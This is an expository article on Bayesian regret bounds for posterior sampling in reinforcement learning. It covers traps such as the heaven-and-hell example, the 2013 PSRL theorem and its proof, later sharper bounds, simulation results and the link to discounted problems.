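# Bayesian regret bounds for posterior sampling in discounted and infinite-horizon reinforcement learning

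## Regret in an unknown environment and the problem of traps

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that start out ignorant of their environment and should improve by taking actions and observing the rewards and changes that follow. Posterior sampling is one rule for choosing those actions. The agent draws a model of the environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that model for a while, updates its beliefs, and draws again. An agent that has to learn earns less than one that knew the environment from the first step. This shortfall is its regret, and a regret bound is a proven upper limit on it.

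If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than T over T steps, so a bound of T is trivial. A bound of T/2 is hardly better, since it allows an agent to keep losing half a point per step without ever improving. Useful bounds are sublinear in T, which means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A regret of √T, for instance, averages 0.01 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million. Whether any rule can achieve sublinear regret depends first on whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

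### Environments, policies and value

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. In state s the agent picks an action a, receives a reward with mean r(s, a), here always between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a stationary policy chooses them from the current state alone. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that knows its MDP needs only a stationary policy and gains nothing from a longer memory. An agent that is still learning does need memory, because its history is all the evidence it has. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) accordingly treats a learning algorithm as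 a policy whose actions depend on the whole history, and uses sublinear expected regret to separate reasonable learning procedures from arbitrary history-dependent policies.

To compare policies one has to add up rewards, and there are three usual ways. The first is the expected total over a fixed number of steps:

V_T(π) = E[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T ]

The second runs for ever but shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

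V_γ(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

The third is the long-run average reward, also called the gain, which ignores any finite stretch of good or bad luck at the start:

λ(π) = limit, as T grows, of V_T(π) / T

Discounting needs a closer look, since it creates a horizon where there was none. Take γ = 0.99. A reward 100 steps ahead counts for 0.37 of its face value and one 500 steps ahead for less than 0.01. All the weights together sum to

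1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100,

while the first 100 of them sum to

(1 − 0.99^100) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ (1 − 0.366) / 0.01 ≈ 63.4.

With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total discount weight and the first 300 about 95%, which is why 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon. It is also the largest discounted value any policy can have when rewards are at most 1. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes a discounted problem as quite similar to one that ends after some multiple of 1/(1−γ) steps. This comparison is reasonable for planning, but an agent usually starts again when a finite problem ends, while a discounted agent is not returned to its starting state after 100 steps.

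### Prior, posterior and regret

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution φ over the MDPs it might be in. After each observation, it computes the posterior by multiplying each MDP's probability by the probability of that observation under the MDP, then rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and some action opens a door with probability 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. If the agent takes the action once and the door opens, the odds in favor of the first environment go from 1:1 to 2:1, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

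Now fix one environment M and let V_T(best, M) be the most that any policy could expect to earn there in T steps. The regret of a policy π in M is

R_T(π, M) = V_T(best, M) − V_T(π, M).

Since the agent does not know M, this is a whole list of numbers, one for each environment. Bayesian regret averages the list over the prior:

BR_T(π, φ) = E[ R_T(π, M) ], with M drawn from φ.

Worst-case regret takes the largest entry over some class of environments:

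WR_T(π) = max over M in the class of R_T(π, M).

In problems without a natural end, authors mostly replace the best T-step total by T times the best average reward, and get the average-reward regret

T λ(M) − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T),

where λ(M) is the highest average reward that any policy can achieve in M. The change of benchmark costs little where the agent can travel freely. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the two benchmarks then differ by at most a constant times the diameter, a measure of travel time defined below, however large T gets.

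A policy's Bayesian regret is at most its worst-case regret, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves that the worst-case regret of a fixed policy equals its greatest Bayesian regret over all priors, since one of those priors puts all its weight on the worst environment. For posterior sampling, however, a Bayesian bound that holds for every prior is not a worst-case bound, because the policy changes with the prior. The bound covers each policy only under the prior it was built from, so it does not apply to an agent whose prior is wrong.

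A Bayesian regret bound still gives two weaker guarantees about individual environments. First, if the prior gives environment M probability p, the expected regret in M is at most the Bayesian regret divided by p, because no other term in the average is negative. With p = 1/1000 the bound is a thousand times larger, and with a continuous prior, where each environment has probability zero, there is no guarantee. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, make a related argument for any MDP with non-zero prior probability, and remark that most of the literature bounds the worst case instead. Second, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with finitely many candidate MDPs and a finite horizon, the minimum Bayesian regret under the hardest prior equals the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. A Bayesian bound that holds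 for every prior therefore implies that some policy meets it in every environment, but doesn't identify that policy. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) uses Bayesian bounds in this way to derive worst-case ones.

### Getting from one state to another

Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, sort MDPs into four classes by which states the agent can reach. In an ergodic MDP, every policy eventually takes the agent from any state to any other. In a unichain MDP, every policy settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, perhaps after passing through others that it leaves for good. In a communicating MDP, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good, but each of the remaining states can be reached from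 any other under some policy. This last class includes the other three.

The distinction between communicating and weakly communicating MDPs comes up often in the design of state spaces. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a standard taxi-driving problem whose states combine the positions of the taxi and passenger with the destination. Of its 500 states, 100 cannot be reached from any permitted starting point. These states are harmless to an agent that knows they are unreachable, but an optimistic learner, which assumes the best about whatever it has not yet seen, keeps trying to reach them.

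Two numbers measure how well connected an MDP is. The diameter D, which Auer and colleagues introduced, is the longest expected journey between two states when the agent travels as fast as possible:

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′ ).

The diameter D is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. The argument for using it to measure difficulty is that exploration may land the agent in a bad part of the MDP, where it needs about D steps to get out and loses up to one point of reward on each step.

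The span measures what the detour costs in reward instead of in time. In a weakly communicating MDP the best average reward λ is the same from every starting state, but some states still give a head start over others. The bias h(s) records the head start: it is the expected total reward from s under optimal play, less λ for every step that passes, in the long run. It satisfies

h(s) + λ = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ],

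where the sum runs over the next states s′. Only differences in h matter, so one can set it to zero in any state one likes. The span is the largest value of h minus the smallest.

A chain of three states x, y and z, with some small probability δ, shows how far apart the two numbers can lie.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (only one) | 0 | y with probability δ, otherwise z |
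| y | (only one) | 1/3 | x |
| z | stay | 2/3 | z |
| z | leave | 0 | y with probability δ, otherwise x |

The best policy stays in z, so λ = 2/3. The state that takes longest to reach is y, so the expected time to reach it determines the diameter D. Each step from x or z ends in y with probability only δ, so the expected time is 1/δ, and δ = 0.005 gives D = 200. Reaching any other state takes little more than two steps on average.

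To compute the span, we set h(z) = 0. From y the agent collects 1/3 and moves to x, so h(y) = 1/3 − 2/3 + h(x) = h(x) − 1/3. From x it collects nothing, so h(x) = −2/3 + δ h(y). These equations give h(x) = −(2 + δ) / (3(1 − δ)) and h(y) = −1/(1 − δ). The span is 1/(1 − δ), or 1.005 for δ = 0.005. This is much smaller than the diameter, which includes the 200 steps it takes to reach y even though the agent has no reason to go there. An agent that finds itself in y loses only about one point before it is back in z.

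*Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018) reports the same gain and bias values for a three-state test problem with a diameter of about 1/δ. The optimistic algorithm UCRL kept returning to the uninformative action because its optimistic estimate of the rare state's value was high, and its regret after 25 million steps grew in proportion to 1/δ. The paper's own algorithm, SCAL, which takes an upper limit on the span as an input, had much lower regret. When δ is 0, the diameter is infinite, but the MDP is still weakly communicating and the span is exactly 1. In that case UCRL's regret grew linearly in T, while SCAL found the optimal policy quickly. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) gives another example, a chain whose diameter grows exponentially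 with the number of states while its span never exceeds that number.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most the diameter. Bartlett and Tewari's argument is as follows. Suppose the agent is in state s but would be better off in s′. It can take the quickest route to s′ and play optimally from there. It loses only the reward for the time spent travelling, so s is worse than s′ by at most λ times the travel time.

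The span can also change sharply with a small change in the MDP. Fruit and colleagues describe a family of two-state MDPs in which one action leads to a better state with probability ε. For every ε above 0, the agent should keep trying that action, and both the diameter and the span equal 1/ε. For ε = 0, the agent cannot reach the better state and should settle for an average reward of 1/2, and the span drops to 1/2. With ε = 0.001, the span is 1,000, yet a learner could see no difference from the ε = 0 case for hundreds of steps. If a prior spreads its weight over all values of ε down to 0, no finite B bounds the span, so assuming such a bound restricts what the agent may believe at the start.

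### Heaven and hell

In all of these examples, the agent can eventually reach the best long-run reward from wherever it is. Osband and Van Roy give the simplest example in which it can't. The environment has three states and two actions. The agent starts in s_0, where action 1 leads to s_1 and action 2 leads to s_2, and it can never leave either of those states. One of them is "heaven", which gives reward 1 at every step, and the other is "hell", which gives reward 0 at every step. The agent knows everything except which is which, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

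Let T count the steps on which heaven would pay, and suppose that an algorithm picks action 1 with probability q. If action 1 is the good one, its expected regret is (1 − q)T; if action 2 is, its expected regret is qT. The Bayesian regret is the average,

½ (1 − q) T + ½ q T = T/2,

whatever q is. Nothing the algorithm does afterwards can alter the figure, since afterwards it has no choices that matter. The worst-case regret is the larger of qT and (1 − q)T, which is again at least T/2, and a deterministic algorithm, with q equal to 0 or 1, suffers the full T.

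Hell is a trap, which here means a state that the agent cannot leave and from which it can get less long-run reward than before it entered. The MDP falls outside all four classes. Its diameter is infinite, but so was that of the chain with δ = 0. Unlike in that chain, the best average reward now depends on the state, and is 1 in heaven and 0 in hell. The gap in total reward between the two states grows by one at every step, so no bound B can hold for it.

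What makes the example hard to argue with is how much the agent knows. It has no complicated dynamics to estimate and its prior is exactly right. In many statistical problems that would be half the battle. Kleine Buening and colleagues split Bayesian regret in a way that shows why it gains nothing here. Call a policy Bayes-optimal if it earns the most on average over the prior, taking into account everything it might learn on the way. Then for any policy π,

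Bayesian regret of π = Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy + shortfall of π from the Bayes-optimal policy.

A learner that knows the prior and has unlimited computing power can reduce the second term to zero. It cannot reduce the first, which compares the best possible learner with an oracle that has seen the true environment. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this first term the minimum Bayesian regret and interprets it as the difficulty of the problem, independent of any algorithm. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "irreducible regret" for the loss that arises when a single policy has to act without knowing which of several environments it is in. In the heaven and hell example, the minimum is T/2 and every policy attains it, including posterior sampling, which here amounts to a fair coin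 toss.

The agent can identify its environment with certainty from one reward, but it receives that reward only after making the one decision the information could have improved. Better inference therefore cannot help. A more favorable prior reduces the best policy's Bayesian regret only in proportion to the probability that its chosen action is wrong, so the regret remains linear in T. If action 1 is the good one with probability 0.99, the best policy takes it and has a Bayesian regret of 0.01T. Posterior sampling would still take the other action with probability 0.01, even when action 1 is good, and its Bayesian regret would be 0.0198T, nearly twice as much.

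Expected regret is much smaller when the mistake is reversible. Suppose heaven and hell each have an extra action that pays nothing and returns the agent to s_0 with probability 1/100 per try. An agent that lands in hell then needs 100 steps on average to get out, after which it knows how to reach heaven. It loses about 101 points if it guesses wrong and nothing if it guesses right, so its expected regret is about 50, whether T is 10,000 or 10 million. Without the extra action, expected regret is 5,000 for T = 10,000 and 5 million for T = 10 million.

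### What a sublinear bound has to assume

It follows that no algorithm, including posterior sampling, can guarantee sublinear regret in all MDPs under all priors. A provable bound has to weaken this guarantee, and there are four ways to do so.

Most authors restrict the environments. Auer and colleagues assume a finite diameter and comment that this seems necessary for interesting bounds. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) takes its worst case only over weakly communicating MDPs whose span is below a fixed limit. Abstracts don't always state such conditions. The abstract of Fruit and colleagues' paper on non-communicating MDPs claims efficient learning in any finite MDP with no prior knowledge, but the paper also assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Heaven and hell is a finite MDP that fails this condition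 at the first step, because nothing leads back to s_0. The paper deals well with states that the agent can never enter, but its assumption excludes states that the agent can enter and never leave.

A second way to deal with traps is to reset the agent. In the setting of Osband and colleagues, time is divided into episodes of H steps, and each episode starts from a state drawn from a fixed distribution, so the agent can be stuck in a trap for at most H steps before it is reset. If the heaven-and-hell example is run in such episodes, always starting from s_0, a wrong guess loses the agent H points in the first episode, and from the second episode on it knows the answer. The total expected regret is therefore H/2, regardless of the number of episodes.

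Changing the definition of regret can also improve the bound, but it doesn't help an agent already in hell. The formulas above compare the agent with an optimal policy that started at the same time in the same state. Auer and colleagues contrast this with an older definition that compares rewards along the path the learner actually took. Under the older definition, an agent in hell incurs no further regret, because even an optimal policy would earn nothing there. Discounting also changes the measure, by capping the total loss at 1/(1−γ).

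The remaining possibility is to let the agent ask questions of a mentor who knows the environment. In heaven and hell, one question before the first action reduces the regret from T/2 to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a more general result. Under conditions on the complexity of the policies considered, there is an algorithm that achieves sublinear regret in MDPs that may contain traps, and the number of questions it asks is also sublinear in T.

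## Posterior sampling when the environment resets

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) got its first regret bound thirteen years after the method was introduced. The bound applies to the episodic setting, where the environment resets after every H steps, which limits how much reward a single mistake can lose.

### One sampled model per episode

The idea of acting on a random draw from one's beliefs goes back to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson, hence the other name, Thompson sampling. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, carried it over to MDPs. Strens's agent makes one draw per trial, so episode k runs as follows:

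1. Draw an MDP M_k from the posterior, given everything observed before episode k.
2. Compute the policy μ_k that earns the most in M_k over H steps, working backwards from the last step.
3. Follow μ_k for H steps and record the rewards and transitions.
4. Update the posterior.

Drawing a whole model is fairly easy. The usual prior for the transition probabilities of one state-action pair is a Dirichlet distribution, which is specified by a count for each possible next state. Suppose there are three next states, the prior gives each a count of 1, and the agent has since reached the first state four times and the third once. The counts are now 5, 1 and 2. On average a draw gives the second state a probability of 1/8, but the standard deviation is 0.11, so some draws make that state quite likely. If every count were a hundred times larger, the standard deviation would be about 0.012. The agent's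 behavior therefore varies a lot where it has little data and hardly at all where it has plenty, and nobody has to set a rate of exploration by hand.

Other Bayesian methods of the time redrew their models as often as possible. Strens argued for keeping one hypothesis for many steps, because the agent can then test it by exploring consistently. RiverSwim, a standard test environment that Osband and colleagues also used, shows why this matters. Its six states form a chain, and the agent starts at the left end. Swimming left, with the current, always works, while swimming right often fails. The left end gives a small reward and the right end a much larger one, so the best policy is to keep trying to swim right, but an agent that switches hypotheses at every step drifts back to the left end.

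Belomestny and colleagues consider a version with S states in which only the right end gives a reward and an episode lasts S − 1 steps. Their learner takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Until it first reaches the right end, all its estimates are zero and it breaks ties at random, so it needs on the order of 2^S episodes to get there. With 20 states, this is more than half a million episodes. PSRL sometimes draws a model in which the right end is reachable and has a high reward, and then it swims right for the entire episode.

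Strens states in the abstract that the method always converges to the optimal policy in a stationary process with discrete states. Convergence does not limit how much reward the agent loses while learning. In the heaven and hell example, the agent knows the optimal policy after a single reward, but by then it is too late to use it.

### The theorem of 2013 and its proof

Osband and colleagues bounded the cost. Write V(μ, M) for the expected total reward of policy μ over one episode in M, M* for the true MDP and μ* for its optimal policy. The regret of episode k is

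Δ_k = V(μ*, M*) − V(μ_k, M*),

and the theorem states that over T steps, or K = T/H episodes,

E[ Δ_1 + … + Δ_K ] = O( H S √( A T log(SAT) ) ).

Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and M* must be drawn from the agent's prior. The prior is otherwise unrestricted, so it can include environments with traps and link the dynamics of different states in any way.

The proof begins with a simple fact about the draw. Given the history before episode k, the true MDP follows the posterior distribution, and so does M_k, because the agent drew it from there. For any function g that the history determines, therefore,

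E[ g(M*) | history ] = E[ g(M_k) | history ].

This is the posterior sampling lemma. The drawn environment can still be very different from the true one. In the previous section's example, after the door opened once, the agent assigned probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to its two candidate environments. PSRL draws the first with probability 2/3 regardless of which one is real, so it draws the real one with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. But if the best policy earns 10 points in the first environment and 4 in the second, the expected best value is 8 for both the true environment and the drawn one.

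Applied to the best achievable value, the lemma removes the one quantity in Δ_k that the agent never observes. The expected value of V(μ*, M*) equals that of V(μ_k, M_k), and so

E[ Δ_k ] = E[ V(μ_k, M_k) − V(μ_k, M*) ].

Both terms on the right are values of the policy the agent actually follows, one under the sampled model and one under the true environment. In the first episode of heaven and hell, the sampled model always predicts H points, and the agent receives H or 0 with equal probability, so the expected gap is H/2, which is the regret. An optimistic algorithm handles the same obstacle by inflating its value estimates until they exceed the true optimal value with high probability. PSRL doesn't need to do this, because the optimal value of its sampled model equals the true optimal value on average, provided the prior is correct. If an agent starts out certain that the right end of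 RiverSwim gives no reward, its models will always underestimate the optimal value, and it will never discover the reward there.

The next step splits the gap between promise and delivery into errors at single steps. Let V_k(s′) be the reward that M_k promises from s′ until the end of the episode. Suppose the agent is in state s and μ_k picks action a. The two models may disagree about the immediate reward and about the probabilities of the next state, which gives the one-step error

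e(s, a) = r_k(s, a) − r*(s, a) + Σ [ P_k(s′ | s, a) − P*(s′ | s, a) ] V_k(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. What remains of the gap is the same comparison one step later, averaged over the true next state. Repeating the step H times gives

V(μ_k, M_k) − V(μ_k, M*) = E[ e(s_1, a_1) + … + e(s_H, a_H) ],

where the states and actions are those the agent meets in the true environment. Errors about places the agent doesn't visit drop out. This is what makes learning pay: wherever an error costs something, the agent is collecting the data that will correct it.

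To bound the errors, Osband and colleagues use a confidence set, which contains all MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities lie close to the observed averages. After N visits to a pair (s, a), the permitted distance is

β = √( 14 S log(2SAKt) / N ),

where t is the time at which the episode starts. The distance between two transition distributions here is the sum of the absolute differences of their S probabilities, which is where the S under the root comes from. The true MDP lies outside the set with probability at most 1/K. Since the history alone determines the set, the lemma applies again, and the drawn MDP is outside just as rarely. Each failure costs at most H points, so all failures together cost at most 2H in expectation. The algorithm never computes these sets. They exist only in the proof, so a clumsy choice makes the bound worse and leaves the agent's performance as it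 was.

We now add up the widths over all visits. If the agent visits a pair n times, the terms 1/√N for that pair sum to at most about 2√n. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the T visits are spread evenly, and is then 2√(SAT). Multiplying by √S from the width and by H from the size of V_k gives HS√(AT), up to the logarithm. The bound also needs a small correction, because the agent updates its counts only between episodes and may visit a new pair many times before the next update. This correction adds at most 2H²SA points in total, however large T gets.

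### What the reset does to a trap

The episode length H enters the proof mainly through the value function V_k. An error in a transition probability matters in proportion to how much the possible next states differ in value, and with H steps left they can't differ by more than H. Resetting also limits the loss from a trap, because earlier mistakes don't affect the state where the next episode starts.

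The agent may still have to fall into a trap several times, or into several traps. Suppose that s_0 has A doors, one leading to heaven and the others to separate hells. PSRL tries the doors in random order and opens (A − 1)/2 wrong ones on average, so its expected total regret with resets is H(A − 1)/2, however many episodes follow. Without resets, the agent gets only one try, and its expected regret is (1 − 1/A)T.

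This last figure is consistent with the theorem. If the whole run is a single episode, H equals T, and the bound of order TS√(AT) exceeds the trivial bound of T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the general bound HS√(AT) drops below T, and so becomes informative, only when the number of episodes exceeds S²AH.

### Simulations, and how large the bound is

Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm from the paper that introduced the diameter. They used RiverSwim and random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, both with a reset every 20 steps and without resets. The prior was Dirichlet for the transitions and normal-gamma for the rewards. They report the following total regret over 20 simulations of 10,000 steps.

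| Environment | Reset | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | every 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs | none | 7,300 | 113,000 |
| RiverSwim | every 20 steps | 68.8 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim | none | 106 | 3,640 |

UCRL2 lost 6 to 34 times as much. The random MDPs are drawn from the prior, so they test the average regret that the theorem bounds. They don't quite meet its conditions, because several of the losses on them exceed one point per step, which is impossible with rewards between 0 and 1. RiverSwim is a single environment designed to be hard to explore, so PSRL's success there is evidence about a specific hard case, which a Bayesian bound on average regret can't provide.

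The bound could not have predicted these numbers. The appendix gives it an explicit constant, HS√(30AT log(SAT)). For RiverSwim with resets, S = 6, A = 2 and H = 20, so after 10,000 steps the bound is

20 × 6 × √( 30 × 2 × 10,000 × log(120,000) ) ≈ 318,000.

An agent that earned nothing at all would lose at most 10,000 points, and PSRL lost about 69. To find where the bound becomes informative, we set it equal to T, which gives

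T = 30 H² S² A log(SAT) = 864,000 × log(12T),

and T ≈ 1.65 × 10⁷. For the first 16.5 million steps, or 825,000 episodes, the theorem is compatible with an agent that never learns anything. Even this is generous, because the appendix loses a factor of 2 when it integrates 1/√x. Restoring it moves the crossing point to about 71 million steps.

Most of the slack in the bound comes from the confidence sets. With these values of S, A and H, the width β at the end of the 10,000 steps is below 1 only for state-action pairs with more than 1,563 visits. For the other pairs, the proof uses the largest possible transition error. There are 12 pairs, so the average pair has 833 visits. The simulated agent learned to swim right long before the width fell below 1 for any pair.

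### From S to √S

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) begins its explanation of this slack with an environment that has no decisions. Each episode moves the agent to one of 2N states at random, and that state gives a reward of either 0 or 1. After n episodes, a plain average estimates the expected reward to within about 1/√n, whatever N is. UCRL2's confidence set lets the estimates for all the states err in the favorable direction at once, so its optimistic estimate gets worse as N grows. In the paper's computations from 1,000 episodes of data, UCRL2's estimates became badly inflated while PSRL's stayed stable.

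In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) quantify the difference. Let p be the uniform distribution over S next states and p̂ the observed frequencies after n visits. If we fix the values of the next states in advance, anywhere between 0 and H, the expected error in their average is at most H/(2√n). If we instead choose the values after seeing p̂, to maximize the error, the expected error is of order H√(S/n). With S = 100 and n = 10,000, the two errors are 0.005H and about 0.04H. The 2013 proof allows for the worst choice of values at every step, which accounts for one of its two factors of √S.

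For PSRL with independent Dirichlet priors on the transition probabilities, Osband and Van Roy state a Bayesian regret bound of Õ(H√(SAT)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Their main tool compares Dirichlet and normal distributions. Suppose X is an average of fixed values between 0 and 1, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose counts sum to n ≥ 2, and Y is a normal variable with the same mean and with variance 1/n. Then E[u(X)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for any convex increasing function u. The variance of Y doesn't depend on the number of possible next states, so errors shrink like 1/√n however many there are.

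This comparison is difficult to apply because the values aren't fixed. V_k comes from the same drawn model as the transition probabilities it multiplies, so a draw that makes some next state likely may also change what that state is worth. The appendix replaces V_k with the worst list of values between 0 and H, and applies the comparison to each list separately. But the worst list depends on the draw, and the calculation by Goo and Hong suggests that taking the worst one brings back the factor √S. As written, then, the argument has a gap. The gap closes if each step of the episode has its own transition rules, independent under the prior, because the value from step h + 1 onwards then doesn't depend on the rules for step h. The later work doesn't depend on the doubtful step. Goo and Hong list the bound among the established results, and their own theorem gives a better rate under weaker conditions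 when K is large and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Osband and Van Roy also show that PSRL inherits guarantees from optimistic algorithms. If such an algorithm picks the best policy and model from a confidence set, and the standard proof bounds its worst-case regret by f with probability at least 1 − 1/T, then PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most 2f + 2. This holds even if nobody can run the optimistic algorithm in reasonable time. Goo and Hong point out that the guarantee for UCBVI, the optimistic method with the best known rate, can't carry over to PSRL in this way, because UCBVI's inflated values need not be the values of any single MDP.

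A factor of √H was still open. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true rate is Õ(√(HSAT)) and tested this on a chain with N states and episodes of N steps, where an agent receives a reward only if it goes right at every step. They counted the episodes until the average regret fell to 0.1. This number should grow like N⁵ if regret is HS√(AT), like N⁴ if it is H√(SAT), and like N³ at the conjectured rate. Over chains of up to 100 states, the growth was almost exactly N⁵ for UCRL2 and N³ for PSRL. A variant of PSRL that adds normal noise to the values, instead of drawing a model, matched N⁴. The chains were again hard cases chosen by hand rather than drawn from the prior, so none of the three bounds covers this agreement.

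### The minimax rate under any prior

Goo and Hong prove a bound that no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithms, once there are enough episodes. It holds for PSRL exactly as Strens described it and for every prior. Their main theorem lets rewards and transition rules differ from one step of the episode to the next. There are then SAH distributions to learn instead of SA, which makes the problem harder by a factor of √H. For some constant C, and with logarithmic factors left out,

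Bayesian regret ≤ C √( S A H³ K ) + C S² A H².

Existing lower bounds show that, under the hardest prior, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(SAH³K) for large K. A corollary covers the older setting, where the rules are the same at every step, and gives a leading term of √(SAH²K), or √(HSAT), which is the conjectured rate. The leading terms, without logarithms, compare as follows.

| Theorem | Rules within an episode | Prior | In episodes | In steps |
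|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | the same at every step | any | S√(AH³K) | HS√(AT) |
| 2017 | the same at every step | independent Dirichlet | √(SAH³K) | H√(SAT) |
| 2026 | the same at every step | any | √(SAH²K) | √(HSAT) |
| 2026 | may change with the step | any | √(SAH³K) | H√(SAT) |

Covering every prior matters. The 2017 theorem requires independent priors, which excludes heaven and hell, where one reward in s_1 also reveals the reward in s_2. Much of what people know about an unfamiliar environment links its parts in this way. For example, if one door in a corridor opens inwards, the others probably do too.

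The proof starts as in 2013, with the lemma and the one-step errors, and then treats the troublesome coupling between P_k and V_k differently. Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies p̂ between the drawn and the true transition probabilities. With V* for the optimal value in the true MDP, the transition error at a visited state-action pair splits into three terms:

(P_k − P*) V_k = (P_k − p̂) V_k + (p̂ − P*) V* + (p̂ − P*) (V_k − V*).

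Each product here is a sum over next states, and multiplying out confirms the identity. The terms (P_k − p̂)V_k and (p̂ − P*)V* each pair one model's probabilities with that model's own values, so only (p̂ − P*)(V_k − V*) mixes the two models.

The confidence set in this proof consists of all models that pass the following test. A model M passes if its optimal values, averaged over the next states that the agent reached, are close to the average that M predicts. For any fixed M, these values are a fixed list of numbers, so ordinary inequalities for averages apply and no factor of S arises. The true model passes in all K episodes with probability at least 1 − 1/(4K). The test depends only on the history, so by the posterior sampling lemma the drawn model passes just as often, even though its values depend on the draw. This bounds the two matched terms without assuming independence.

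The mixed term still needs the worst-case treatment and its factor of √S. What saves the bound is that the term is small, and to show this the proof has to keep track of variances. After N visits, the error in an average is about √(variance/N), where the variance is that of the next state's value. At a single step this can be as large as H²/4, so a crude count over H steps gives something of order H³. But the steps of an episode can't all be so risky. An agent that has just fallen into hell has nothing left to lose until the reset. For any values v_h between −H and H that are zero after the last step, Goo and Hong prove that

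E[ sum of variances of v_{h+1} ] ≤ 2H × E[ sum of | v_h(s_h) − average of v_{h+1} | ].

The differences on the right measure how much the value drops in one step on average. For V*, the drop is the reward collected plus whatever the agent loses by a poor choice of action. Over an episode these add up to at most H + Δ_k, so the variances sum to at most 2H² + 2HΔ_k, a factor of H less than the crude count. The sum of 1/N over all visits is about SAH, up to a logarithm. Combining the two by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

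√(SAH) × √(KH²) = √(SAH³K),

which is the leading term of the theorem.

The rewards almost cancel in the difference V_k − V*. Its average drop contains only the errors of the drawn model and the agent's loss from poor choices, so the variances sum to at most 2H times the sum of the one-step errors and the regret. They become small as the agent learns. Bounding the variance of the difference through the separate variances of V_k and V* would lose this cancellation, so every episode would contribute another H² and the extra √S would return in the leading term.

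Let R stand for the regret and the accumulated model errors together. The mixed term contributes about √(S²AH² × R), so the argument ends in an inequality of the form

R ≤ a + √(bR), with a = √(SAH³K) and b = S²AH².

Since √(bR) is at most R/2 + b/2, we get R ≤ 2a + b. The worst-case treatment contributes the term b, which grows with K only through logarithms.

This lower-order term matters when K is small. The ideal bound for all K would be the smaller of HK and √(SAH³K), which improves on the trivial bound HK after SAH episodes. The theorem's bound takes at least S²AH episodes to improve on HK. For S = 6, A = 2 and H = 20, these thresholds are 240 and 1,440 episodes, before constants and logarithms. Unlike for the 2013 bound, one can't compute a crossing point, because C is unspecified. The leading term becomes larger than the lower-order term only after about S³AH episodes, here 8,640.

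Goo and Hong assume that the agent samples exactly from the posterior and solves each sampled model exactly. For an arbitrary correlated prior, sampling alone may be very hard. They also extend the method to MDPs whose transition probabilities are combinations of known features with d unknown weights per step. With known rewards, the regret in this setting is Õ(d√(H³K)), which does not depend on the number of states.

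Minimax optimality here refers to the worst prior, not the worst environment. The algorithms that Belomestny and colleagues list as having tight worst-case bounds all add some form of optimism to the sampling. Information-theoretic proofs have so far needed stronger assumptions about the prior to get close to the same rate.

### Reading the episode length as a discount horizon

Osband and colleagues suggest that their theorem also applies to problems that aren't episodic. They write that one can learn any problem with discount factor γ by taking H proportional to 1/(1−γ), and that even without resets one can bound PSRL's regret against all policies that work over a horizon of H or less. Osband and Van Roy give the correspondence as γ = 1 − 1/H in a footnote, but leave analyzing the discounted case to future work.

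For planning, a discounted problem can be approximated by one that stops after H steps, with H proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Stopping there discards at most γ^H/(1 − γ) in value. With γ = 0.99, a policy can earn at most 100, and this limit on the loss falls below 1 only when H reaches 459. A good approximation therefore needs H closer to 5/(1 − γ) than to 1/(1 − γ), and the 2013 regret bound grows in proportion to H. The episodic problem matches the discounted one exactly if the environment restarts with probability 1 − γ after every step, because the expected total reward of an episode then equals the discounted value. Episodes then vary in length, which the theorem doesn't allow for, but the environment really does reset, so the agent doesn't stay trapped for long.

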